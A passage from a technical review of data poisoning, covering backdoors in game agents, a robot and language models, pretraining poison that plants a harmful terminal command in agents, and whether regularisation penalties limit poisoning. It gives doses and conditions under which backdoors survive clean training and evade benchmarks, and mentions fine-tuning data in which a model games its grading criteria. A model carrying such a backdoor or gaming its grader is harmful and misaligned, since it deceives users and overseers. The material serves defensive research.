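The backdoor sometimes reduced the agent's normal performance. In Pong with the convolutional network, the normal return was 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after the attack with a signal probability of 3%, a loss of 19%. A developer would notice this loss only by training a clean agent for comparison. At a signal probability of 1%, the normal return was 18.8 and the success rate was almost the same as at 3%. In Surround, the backdoor mostly survived another 128,000 steps of practice against ordinary opponents, which lowered its success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

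These experiments all took place in games and simulators. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy backdoor also worked on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, while the robot kept its normal performance.

### A few hundred documents

Language models learn from so much text that even a tiny fraction can be an unrealistic amount for an adversary to write. Researchers had assumed that larger models, which train on more text, would need proportionally more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned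 documents at random positions.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. Text is already visibly damaged at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Halving or doubling the amount of clean training text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

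The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed much the same even though the fraction fell by a factor of 22. A safety threshold stated as a fraction would therefore be misleading. A limit of 0.001% would allow about 70 of these documents in the smallest model's training data, which is too few for the attack, but about 1,550 in the largest model's, which is six times as many as the attack needed.

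The result held in other settings. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model saw. The model needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into the same training step. They suspect that the number of separate steps containing poison matters, which would fit the calculation with the weight v. They also fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

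Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant because almost any nonsense counts as success. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the researchers chose it because they could measure it directly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Earlier work had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the experiment with German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also notes that adversaries have more difficulty getting poisoned documents into a training set than writing enough of them.

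### An action that survives agent training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by Hu, Hu and colleagues, a different group from the one that poisoned a world model, tested a harmful action together with the training that follows pretraining. The agent types commands into a terminal, and the adversary wants it to download and run a program of the adversary's choice. The adversary can add documents to the pretraining text but has no access to any later stage.

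In one experiment, researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Every model then went through three training stages without poison, learning first from example answers, then from human preferences between answers, and finally by trial and error on terminal tasks. Some models had a rare trigger, which the adversary must get into the agent's input, while others had an everyday trigger, which can occur in a user's own request.

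The table shows success rates after all training, averaged over three runs. The model received each request 32 times. The share of requests on which it issued the harmful command at least once matters if an adversary gets many chances. The rate per try shows how likely the command is on a single attempt.

| Parameters | Everyday trigger, at least once in 32 tries (%) | Everyday trigger, per try (%) | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries (%) | Rare trigger, per try (%) |
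|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The clean stages removed very little of the backdoor. For the largest model with the everyday trigger, the rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It was only 30.2% right after pretraining. Training the model as an agent made the backdoor usable, because the model then learned the format in which agents receive requests.

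With the rare trigger, the backdoor worked on only some requests. If every try had the same 1.8% chance of success, roughly 40% of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. Results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the everyday trigger, the rate over 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and clean models never issued it.

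A poisoned share of 0.1% sounds small, but here it amounted to roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower doses, with one run each:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least once in 32 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8 |
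| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8 |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Everyday | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0 |

With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command in about 1 try in 1,400. With 250, it never did at any of the three sizes. The documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text. But 2,500 of them contained more text than the 250 documents that produced gibberish, and the backdoor was still barely present. The planted command was harder to learn, had to persist through more training, or both.

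Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts these results well. The same 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in one model and less than 1% in the other two, and the share was highest in the model with the lowest success rate. Single runs are noisy, but the wording of the documents also had a large effect. When Hu and colleagues wrote them in two different ways, one version gave the 92.7% in the first table and the other gave 3.2%, at the same dose and model size.

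Models in current use are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Attack success rose with model size over the range tested, and Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data, seemingly a safe response to possible poisoning, created a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can still pick up a trait from such data if it started as a copy of the model that generated them. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on the lists and asked it everyday questions that mentioned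 the name.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers in German (%) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0 |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0 |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4.0 |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72.0 |

The same model generated the clean lists without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model still answered in English when a prompt did not mention the chosen name. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers was zero when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and zero when all were poisoned.

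In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. The model tends to connect German with the number task, and everyday questions do not contain that task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model with an L2 penalty, which gives the share L of the trait that appears when the name is present:

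$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves L at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is.

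The model fits the general pattern but not every result. For a fixed total of poisoned and clean lists, it predicts a peak near an even split, but the experiment found the peak at 30%. It also implies that poisoned lists alone never work, yet a smaller model from another family learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

Clean data had similar effects in other experiments. In one set of fine-tuning examples, a model gamed its grading criteria under instructions that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instructions. When the examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under normal instructions, the rate stayed at 4.5%, about the same as before any fine-tuning.

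The same effect appeared in an image classifier, where clean data extended an existing backdoor to new digits. Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The resulting classifier labelled 9.8% of images of other digits as 7 when they carried the trigger. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. On the digits 0 to 4, the trigger worked almost every time with or without the clean images.

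Clean data that was less similar to the poison had a weaker effect, and general instructions had no effect in the German experiment. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions reduced the share of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the source of the replacements. Very large amounts of clean data also weakened the backdoor again, once a typical training step contained less than one poisoned example.

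### Count, fraction or contrast

When clean data never contain the trigger and the planted behaviour stays the same, the number of poisoned records is the best predictor of whether a backdoor takes hold. The gibberish study met these conditions, and *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern when fine-tuning an agent to make a hidden tool call. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction.

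The number of poisoned examples needed varies between backdoors, though. The gibberish took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, the tool call about 1,000 examples, and the terminal command at least many thousands of documents. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across behaviours and model sizes. One 8-billion-parameter model was among the easiest to give a backdoor that switches off refusals, but it resisted one that causes misclassification. The misclassification backdoor worked at or near 100% in two smaller models.

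The poisoned fraction matters when clean records counteract the poison. They usually do in an indiscriminate attack, because every clean record trains the model towards the right answer. They can also counteract a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally. Suppose the trigger appears, with the correct action, in 1 of every 10,000 clean records, and an adversary adds 250 poisoned records. Among a million clean records, 100 contain the trigger, so the poisoned records outnumber them. Among 100 million, 10,000 contain it, and the same 250 poisoned records make up only 2.4% of all records with the trigger. The relevant fraction is the adversary's share of the records that contain the trigger, which can be very different from its share of the whole dataset.

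The poisoned fraction also affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. Gong and colleagues found that normal returns fell further as they raised this fraction from 10% towards 40%. In *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model tended to make the harmful tool call even without the trigger, which a developer could easily catch.

Contrast with clean data matters most in fine-tuning, where all the poison may share one task and format. When Souly and colleagues attacked a chat model's refusals, they always paired each poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. They varied only the number of harmless instructions, so the contrast was present from the start. Their finding that 100,000 clean examples made little difference to the attack therefore need not contradict the results of Clarke and colleagues.

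There is less evidence for policies. Gong and colleagues always replaced a set percentage of the log, which came to about 10,000 transitions for the driving task and 200,000 for Hopper. The tasks differ in so many other ways that we cannot tell from the results whether the count or the percentage mattered. Clarke and colleagues did not test policies, but a robot's training data could contain the same ambiguity. If every demonstration from one supplier shows the same task and the same unusual signal, a policy trained on that batch alone may not respond to the signal in other tasks. Adding clean demonstrations of the same task could provide the contrast the policy needs to learn to respond to the signal, so a developer who tests the batch separately could approve data that later produce a backdoor.

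## Do L1 and L2 penalties limit general loss of accuracy?

An indiscriminate attack, unlike a backdoor, has to change how a model treats ordinary inputs, so a penalty on the weights ought to limit the damage. Researchers who tested this reached opposite conclusions, largely because they set the penalty strength λ differently.

### Penalised malware detectors that failed

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear models that detect malicious PDF files by counting how often each of 114 keywords occurs in a file's internal structure. The models differed only in their penalty. LASSO uses L1, ridge regression uses L2, and the elastic net used an equal mixture of the two. Each model trained on 300 files plus up to 75 from the adversary, which made up at most 20% of the final training set. The experimenters limited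 the adversary by capping every keyword count at 20.

LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%, averaged over five random samples of the data. Ridge regression and the elastic net did only slightly better. Copies of random training files with flipped labels did far less damage. Poison computed from another 300 files of the same kind worked about as well, so the adversary didn't need the real training data.

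An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO also selects which keywords to use. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 keywords with the largest weights before and after the attack. They used an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight keywords for two random sets of 30 out of 114. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index was close to zero. This shows that the attack disrupted the selection, but it doesn't support their conclusion that an adversary can control which keywords the model selects. The adversary was maximising error and never tried to make the model choose particular keywords.

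Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness of L1 to its reliance on few inputs. Using few inputs makes a model less sensitive to random variation in the data, but poison pushes the model consistently in one direction, and the adversary has to shift only a few weights. Ridge regression spreads its weight over more keywords, so one record changes the selection less.

Attacks that use substitute data may not succeed on other problems. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some LASSO problems are safe from an adversary who cannot see the training data but highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, a few poison records can make LASSO select one particular irrelevant input, but the adversary has to see the data to know which one.

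All three malware detectors had a penalty, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether an unpenalised detector would have done better or worse. The experiment does show that penalised models can fail badly under attack.

### Letting the developer respond

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London replied that the choice of λ explains much of this failure. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, they called the 2015 findings "overly pessimistic", arguing that Xiao and colleagues chose λ as if the data were clean and kept the same value however much poison the adversary added. A developer who suspects poisoning could choose a new value.

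To choose well, the developer needs some records without poison. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds back one part of the training data after another to compare values of λ, does not provide them, because the held-back parts contain poison too. The Imperial group therefore assumes a small trusted set. The developer trains the weights on the poisoned data but picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set. The adversary knows the trusted set as well, and picks the poison that makes the same loss as high as possible:

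$$\min_{\lambda}\; \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; L_{\text{out}}\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \hat\theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{in}}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta,\, \lambda\big)$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in the bilevel attack, except that D_val is now the trusted set. Taken literally, the formula has the developer fix λ before the adversary responds. In practice, the adversary usually poisons the data first and the developer tunes λ afterwards. Choosing λ second can only help the developer, so an exact solution would tend to overstate the damage.

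As with the earlier attacks, an exact solution is infeasible to compute, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues approximate it by updating the poison and λ together in small steps. Their program copies some training images, gives the copies the wrong label and replaces clean images with them. In each round, it trains the model from fresh weights on the poisoned data with the current λ, then measures the loss on the trusted set. It works back through the training steps to obtain two hypergradients, one for the pixels of the poison and one for λ. It uses these to adjust the pixels to raise the trusted loss, clipping them to the permitted range, and to adjust λ to lower that loss. The poison's labels stay fixed throughout.

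The logistic regression experiment on handwritten digits used 140 of these rounds, each with 140 training steps, and the adversary adjusted 274,400 pixel values at once. Developers often choose λ by training a separate model for every value on a grid, but a grid search would be infeasible with so many variables.

### What a stronger penalty can undo

The 99-record example shows which attacks a developer can counter by changing λ. Adding λw²/2 to half the sum of squared errors changes the fitted slope to

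$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \lambda}$$

The 99 clean records still have x = 1 and y = 1, so the right slope is 1. In the table, the adversary adds one record, and the developer then chooses the best λ using trusted records that resemble the clean ones.

| Poison record | Slope, no penalty | Squared error on clean records | Best λ | Slope with best λ | Squared error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
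| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 5, y = 100 | 4.83 | 14.7 | 475 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 10, y = 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| x = 10, y = −10 | −0.005 | 1.01 | As large as possible | Almost 0 | About 1 |
| x = 5, y = −100 | −3.23 | 17.9 | As large as possible | Almost 0 | About 1 |

The record at x = 5 and y = 100 raises the slope, and λ = 475 brings it back to exactly 1. Without the attack, the same λ would shrink the slope to 0.17. The record at x = 10 and y = 0 lowers the slope, and any penalty would lower it further.

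The two records with negative labels reverse the relation between x and y. No positive λ can change the sign of w, so the developer can only shrink the slope towards zero. This still helps when the reversed slope is steep, cutting the error from 17.9 to about 1. But an adversary who expects the developer to tune λ would choose a record that reverses the slope rather than one that inflates it.

A classifier uses only the sign of its score, so shrinking all its weights by the same factor changes none of its decisions. A penalty helps a classifier by shrinking some weights more than others. Suppose the clean records have a second input, unrelated to y, which is 0.1 in about half of them and −0.1 in the rest. The adversary adds a record whose first input is 0, second input is 1 and label is 30. Without a penalty, the second input gets a weight of about 15, and the model predicts 2.5 for half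 of the clean records and −0.5, which has the wrong sign, for the others.

With λ = 10, the predictions are about 0.66 and 1.16, and every sign is right. The penalty cuts the second input's weight to a sixth but reduces the first input's weight by only 9%, because the clean data contain much more evidence about the first input. Images have many inputs like the second one, such as pixels near the edge that hardly vary. An adversary can easily inflate the weights on these inputs, and a penalty can shrink them with little loss of accuracy.

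### How λ limits the adversary's influence

For an L2 penalty and a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, there is a simple limit on how far poison can move the weights. If λ multiplies the sum of the squared weights and the loss is an average over records, as in the original definition, then replacing a fraction ε of the records gives

$$\lVert \hat w_{\text{poisoned}} - \hat w_{\text{clean}} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\, G}{\lambda}$$

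G is the largest gradient a single permitted record can have. In logistic regression, it is at most the length of the longest permitted input. If no input is longer than 1, then 3% poison with λ = 0.1 can shift any score by at most 0.3. An input that the clean model scores above 0.3 therefore keeps its class under any attack of that size. Squared error gives no such guarantee unless the labels and predictions are bounded, because its gradient grows with the error.

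Raising λ lowers this limit, but it lowers the clean scores too. Once λ is large, both shrink in proportion to 1/λ, so a stronger penalty gives no further protection. By then the weights are roughly proportional to the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. If the permitted range is narrow, a few percent of the records cannot move those averages far, so the classifier resists poisoning well. However, it does not account for how inputs vary together, so it tends to make more mistakes on clean data.

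### Four ways of setting λ under attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran their main experiments, published in 2023, on three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Every training set had 5,000 images. The trusted sets had 500 images for the digits and the clothing and 1,000 for the photographs. Poison images replaced clean ones in batches of 350, up to 1,750, or 35% of the training set. They computed a new attack for each way of setting λ and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

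The table describes the results for logistic regression, which were similar for L1 and L2.

| How the developer sets λ | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed at a large value | Higher, especially on the photographs | Rises moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set for each amount of poison | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, ending close to the large fixed value |

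A penalty chosen on clean data gave little protection. The λ chosen this way is small, because the penalty has little to correct. The 2015 malware detectors had such a penalty, so their failure is unsurprising given this result. The large fixed λ (for L2, 1,000 on the digits and clothing and 10,000 on the photographs) limited the damage but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Tuning avoided most of that loss by keeping λ small until poison appeared.

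The 2021 experiments showed the same pattern for L2 on slightly different tasks, including one with photographs of dogs and fish that a pretrained network had converted into features. There, the tuned model's error stopped rising as the adversary added more poison, and without poison the model did as well as one with λ chosen on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues recommend that organisations that train on untrusted data retune λ regularly.

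Neither paper repeated the attack on PDF files, so these results do not show how much a tuned penalty would have helped the malware detectors. Those detectors had only 300 clean training records and used keyword counts as inputs, so the benefit might have been larger or smaller than it was for the image classifiers.

The loss of clean accuracy from regularisation can also be harder to avoid than it was here. In experiments with hidden triggers on a larger set of photographs, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found that stronger regularisation always lowered test performance.

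### Small networks and their layers

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then attacked networks with two hidden layers. The networks for digits and clothing had 25,393 parameters, and the network for photographs had 198,785. The researchers drew new random starting weights in every round to find poison that worked for more than one training run.

Without a penalty, the networks' error again rose sharply. A large fixed λ kept the error fairly steady but raised it on clean data, while with a tuned λ it rose only moderately. Regularisation made more difference for the networks than for logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the adversary more ways to shift the decision boundary. On clean data, the tuned networks had a lower error than the unpenalised networks or those with the large penalty, so some regularisation was worthwhile even without an attack.

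The experimenters also gave each layer its own λ. As poisoning increased, λ rose faster for the second hidden layer and the output layer than for the first. Above about 20% poison, the first layer's λ also began to climb faster on clothing and photographs. The experimenters infer that later layers are more vulnerable to weak attacks and that strong attacks affect the whole network. This evidence is indirect, because a layer's λ also depends on the usual size of its weights. A more direct test would poison the network while holding some layers fixed. Separate values made almost no difference to accuracy, so a developer could just as well use a single λ.

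### Larger weights and different pixels

In logistic regression, the tuned λ rose and then levelled off as the adversary added poison. Without a penalty, the models' weights grew under attack, and tuning λ prevented most of that growth. The growth resembles the inflation in the 99-record example and suggests that a penalty can undo much of the damage in these tasks, though the size of the weights does not show how many also changed sign.

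Poisoning also changed which pixels the models weighted most heavily. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared these pixels before and after each attack, using the same overlap index as Xiao and colleagues. For a set of 40 pixels out of 784, an index of 0.5 means about 21 of the 40 remained in the set. The index fell with more poison in every setting, as the models came to rely on less relevant pixels. It fell most without a penalty and least with a large one. When the penalty was large, L2 preserved more of the original pixels than L1.

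The tuned models generally lay between these extremes. A large λ would have kept their pixels more stable, but the developer tuned λ to minimise error, and the two aims conflict. A bank that has to explain which inputs drive its decisions might therefore want a stronger penalty than the one that minimises error.

### When a larger trusted set does not help

Whether more trusted data helped the developer depended on the dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set while keeping the training and test sets the same size. The tuned logistic regression had a lower test error with a larger trusted set for the photographs, but with a smaller one for the digits and the clothing.

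The adversary's access to the trusted set probably explains this. Poison designed against a handful of trusted images exploits the peculiarities of those images and does less harm to new ones. A larger trusted set tells the adversary more about the data the model will eventually be used on. Without a penalty, only the adversary used the trusted set, and enlarging it made the attacks on digits and photographs more damaging but hardly changed those on clothing.

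The tuned penalty reduced the damage in all these tests, most of all against strong attacks. Enlarging the trusted set might help a developer more if the set is secret, but the adversary could see it in every experiment.

### How much credit the trusted set deserves

The tuned models used 500 or 1,000 clean records that the other models did not, so part of their advantage could come from the records rather than the penalty. But a large fixed λ, which requires no clean records, limited the damage from heavy poisoning about as well as tuning did. This suggests that the penalty accounted for much of the advantage. The clean records were mainly useful for judging when a strong penalty would do more good than harm.

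It is less clear why a developer with trusted records would use them only to set λ, when the simplest alternative is to train on them and discard everything else. Biggio and colleagues' classifiers did well on clean digits after training on only 100 images, so a model trained on 500 trusted images might distinguish 0 from 8 quite well, with no exposure to poison. The comparison between four ways of setting λ does not include training on the trusted images alone. If that did as well as the tuned penalty, the untrusted data would not have improved accuracy.

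Tuning λ also leaves most of the information in the trusted records unused. In the earlier example of a car in fog, a developer who could only adjust λ might weaken a wrong response but could not reverse it, even if the trusted records contained the right one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods could use trusted data better, for instance by reweighting individual training records. They wanted to show that standard tools already help, and those tools did help on the tasks they tested.

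### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Several simplifications may have weakened the search for poison and made the penalties look better than they are. The program never changed the poison's labels, and it fixed each batch of 350 images before computing the next, so it could not go back and correct earlier batches. It also computed the hypergradients from a limited number of training steps. A better search might do more harm to the penalised models, as Lu and colleagues' search did in 2023 to the accuracy of unpoisoned networks.

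The developer's search for λ was also imperfect. With a lot of poison, the networks with a tuned λ did slightly worse than those with the large fixed λ, although tuning could have chosen the large value. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the gap to local optima in the search, so a better-tuned penalty might protect accuracy more than it did in their experiments.

The 2026 attacks by Costa and colleagues and by Solla and Royset also substantially damaged models with a fixed penalty. Neither group let the developer retune the penalty, so their results do not contradict the Imperial group's.

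Carnerero-Cano (2024) repeats the group's conclusion in a doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, again linking the benefit to learning λ on trusted data. The thesis draws on the same line of experiments, so it is not independent support.

The group's next work treats an L2 penalty as part of an ordinary model and looks elsewhere for protection. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, attacked ridge regression on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. Their adversary trades damage against the risk of detection by maximising

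$$\alpha \cdot (\text{error on clean records}) - (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{risk of detection})$$

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the two quantities are first put on a similar scale. At α = 1, the adversary cares only about damage and tends to place poison far from the clean data. At lower values, the poison stays close to the clean data, each record does less harm, and the adversary needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is realistic for sensor data, because one flaw can expose every device of the same make and extra poisoned records then cost almost nothing.

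They call ridge regression without any further defence "unprotected", and the attacks raised its error most when α was high. The experiments compare ridge regression with and without filters for suspicious records, so they do not show how much damage the penalty prevented. Earlier work cited in the 2023 paper suggests that a stronger L2 penalty can sometimes make outlier filters less effective.

### From two-class images to other models

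The evidence for a tuned penalty comes from two-class models with at most about 200,000 parameters. ResNet-18, the image network in several of the attacks described earlier, has about 11 million. Tuning λ for a network of that size is feasible, because λ is a single number, but computing the strongest attack against the tuned network is much harder. With many classes, a λ that minimises the average loss could also protect the common classes while shrinking the weights that identify a rare one, such as trucks in the vehicle-sound experiment.

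None of the models in these tests was a decision-making agent. A developer can measure a classifier's loss on 500 trusted images, but 500 trusted transitions may give a poor estimate of a new policy's return, because the policy could visit states missing from the trusted log. Tuning λ on such a log would favour policies that predict its recorded actions well, whether or not they earn the highest return.

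The benefit also depends on the attacker's aim. The 2021 and 2023 experiments tested only indiscriminate attacks, which raise the loss on ordinary trusted records and so give the developer a reason to increase λ. A backdoor can leave that loss unchanged, so the developer may have no such reason. Increasing λ might not help anyway, because *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that stronger regularisation tended to make triggers more effective over a realistic range of settings.

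## Do penalties suppress hidden triggers?

A strong penalty may be a poor precaution against backdoors, because penalties work best against patterns supported by only a few odd records. A trigger is the same in every poisoned record and always comes with the same label, so even a simple model can fit it easily.

### When a stronger penalty helps the trigger

Granziol and Flynn, in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derived the attack success rate for ridge regression. Their clean inputs are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the labels are 1 and half are −1, with no relation to the inputs. The adversary takes records from the −1 half, amounting to a fraction ε of the whole set, adds a fixed trigger of strength s to each and changes their labels to 1. The trained model's outputs on new triggered inputs follow a bell curve, and the attack succeeds whenever the output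 is above zero. With no penalty, the published formulas for the curve are

$$\text{average} = \frac{2 s^2 \varepsilon}{1 + s^2 \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{c}{1-c}\left[1 + \varepsilon\left(\frac{s^2\varepsilon/c + 1}{(1+s^2\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)\right]$$

where c is the number of inputs per record divided by the number of records. Most of the variance comes from the model fitting random labels by chance.

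With ε = 1%, c = 0.1 and a trigger of strength 3, the average is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so 69% of triggered inputs land above zero, compared with 50% without the trigger. A trigger of strength 10 succeeds more than 99% of the time.

The published average appears to be twice as large as it should be. As the trigger gets stronger, the formula approaches 2, but a least-squares fit would approach 1 because every poisoned record has the label 1. The proof treats the original labels of the poisoned records as balanced, although all of them come from the −1 half. The table shows success rates with and without this correction, and how they change as λ rises from 0 to 1.

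| Trigger strength | λ | Average, as published | Spread | Success, as published | Success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 70% | 61% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.16 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The penalty lowers the weight on the trigger, which lowers the average output. But it also stops the model from fitting random labels, so the spread of outputs falls faster than the average, and fewer triggered inputs produce outputs below zero by chance. The correction halves the average at every λ, so it doesn't change the direction of the effect.

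Granziol and Flynn report that a penalty helps the adversary for values typical of handwritten digits (c of about 0.013) with about 1% poison, but they do not find that it always does. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, lower weight decay, the usual form of L2 regularisation for networks, also reduced attack success when the learning rate was normal and the poisoning fraction was low.

### A trigger that has to outweigh the right answer

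The labels in that model are random, so a triggered input contains no evidence for its true class and the trigger only has to overcome noise. In a photograph of a stop sign, the trigger would also have to overcome plenty of evidence for the true class.

Suppose a ridge regression has two inputs. The first equals the true class (1 or −1), and the second is the trigger, which is 0 in clean records. The adversary again controls 1% of the records, all from class −1, and adds the trigger to them and changes their labels to 1. The table gives the model's output on a triggered record from class −1. A positive output means the backdoor works.

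| λ | Output, trigger strength 3 | Output, trigger strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.25 |

A moderate penalty removes the weaker backdoor, and the model still classifies every clean record correctly. The penalty shrinks the trigger's weight more because only 1% of the records support it. The stronger trigger still works because it needs only a small weight to change the output.

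Experiments on real images show a similar pattern. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the training data for several simple classifiers, each trained on 1,500 images of two classes. Strongly regularised classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly, and some settings combined high clean accuracy with a low attack success rate. Fewer settings did so when the trigger was larger or more visible. The paper is less clear about linear classifiers, because one sentence describes the safe settings as weakly regularised, which contradicts its other conclusions.

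Cinà and colleagues therefore advise developers to regularise as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. This is reasonable against a faint trigger, but developers don't know how strong the trigger is.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, looks even less promising in the two-input example. Randomly dropping inputs from a linear regression acts on average like an L2 penalty that is scaled, for each weight, by the average square of its input. The trigger is nearly always 0, so its average square is small and dropout barely penalises its weight. If training drops each input half the time, the output on a triggered record is 0.25 whatever the trigger's strength, and the backdoor works. Dropout inside a deep network may behave differently.

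Penalties may also be less effective in a network than linear models suggest. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with one that can also learn a single quadratic feature, which is assumed to line up with the trigger. If the poisoning fraction falls by a factor of 100, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the same success rate, but the quadratic model needs one only about 3 times as strong. In a test based on the digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic feature and 15% without it. Neither model had a penalty, so the results do not show how much one would help, but they suggest that a penalty strength λ chosen from a linear analysis may be too small for a network.

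### Penalising sensitivity to the input

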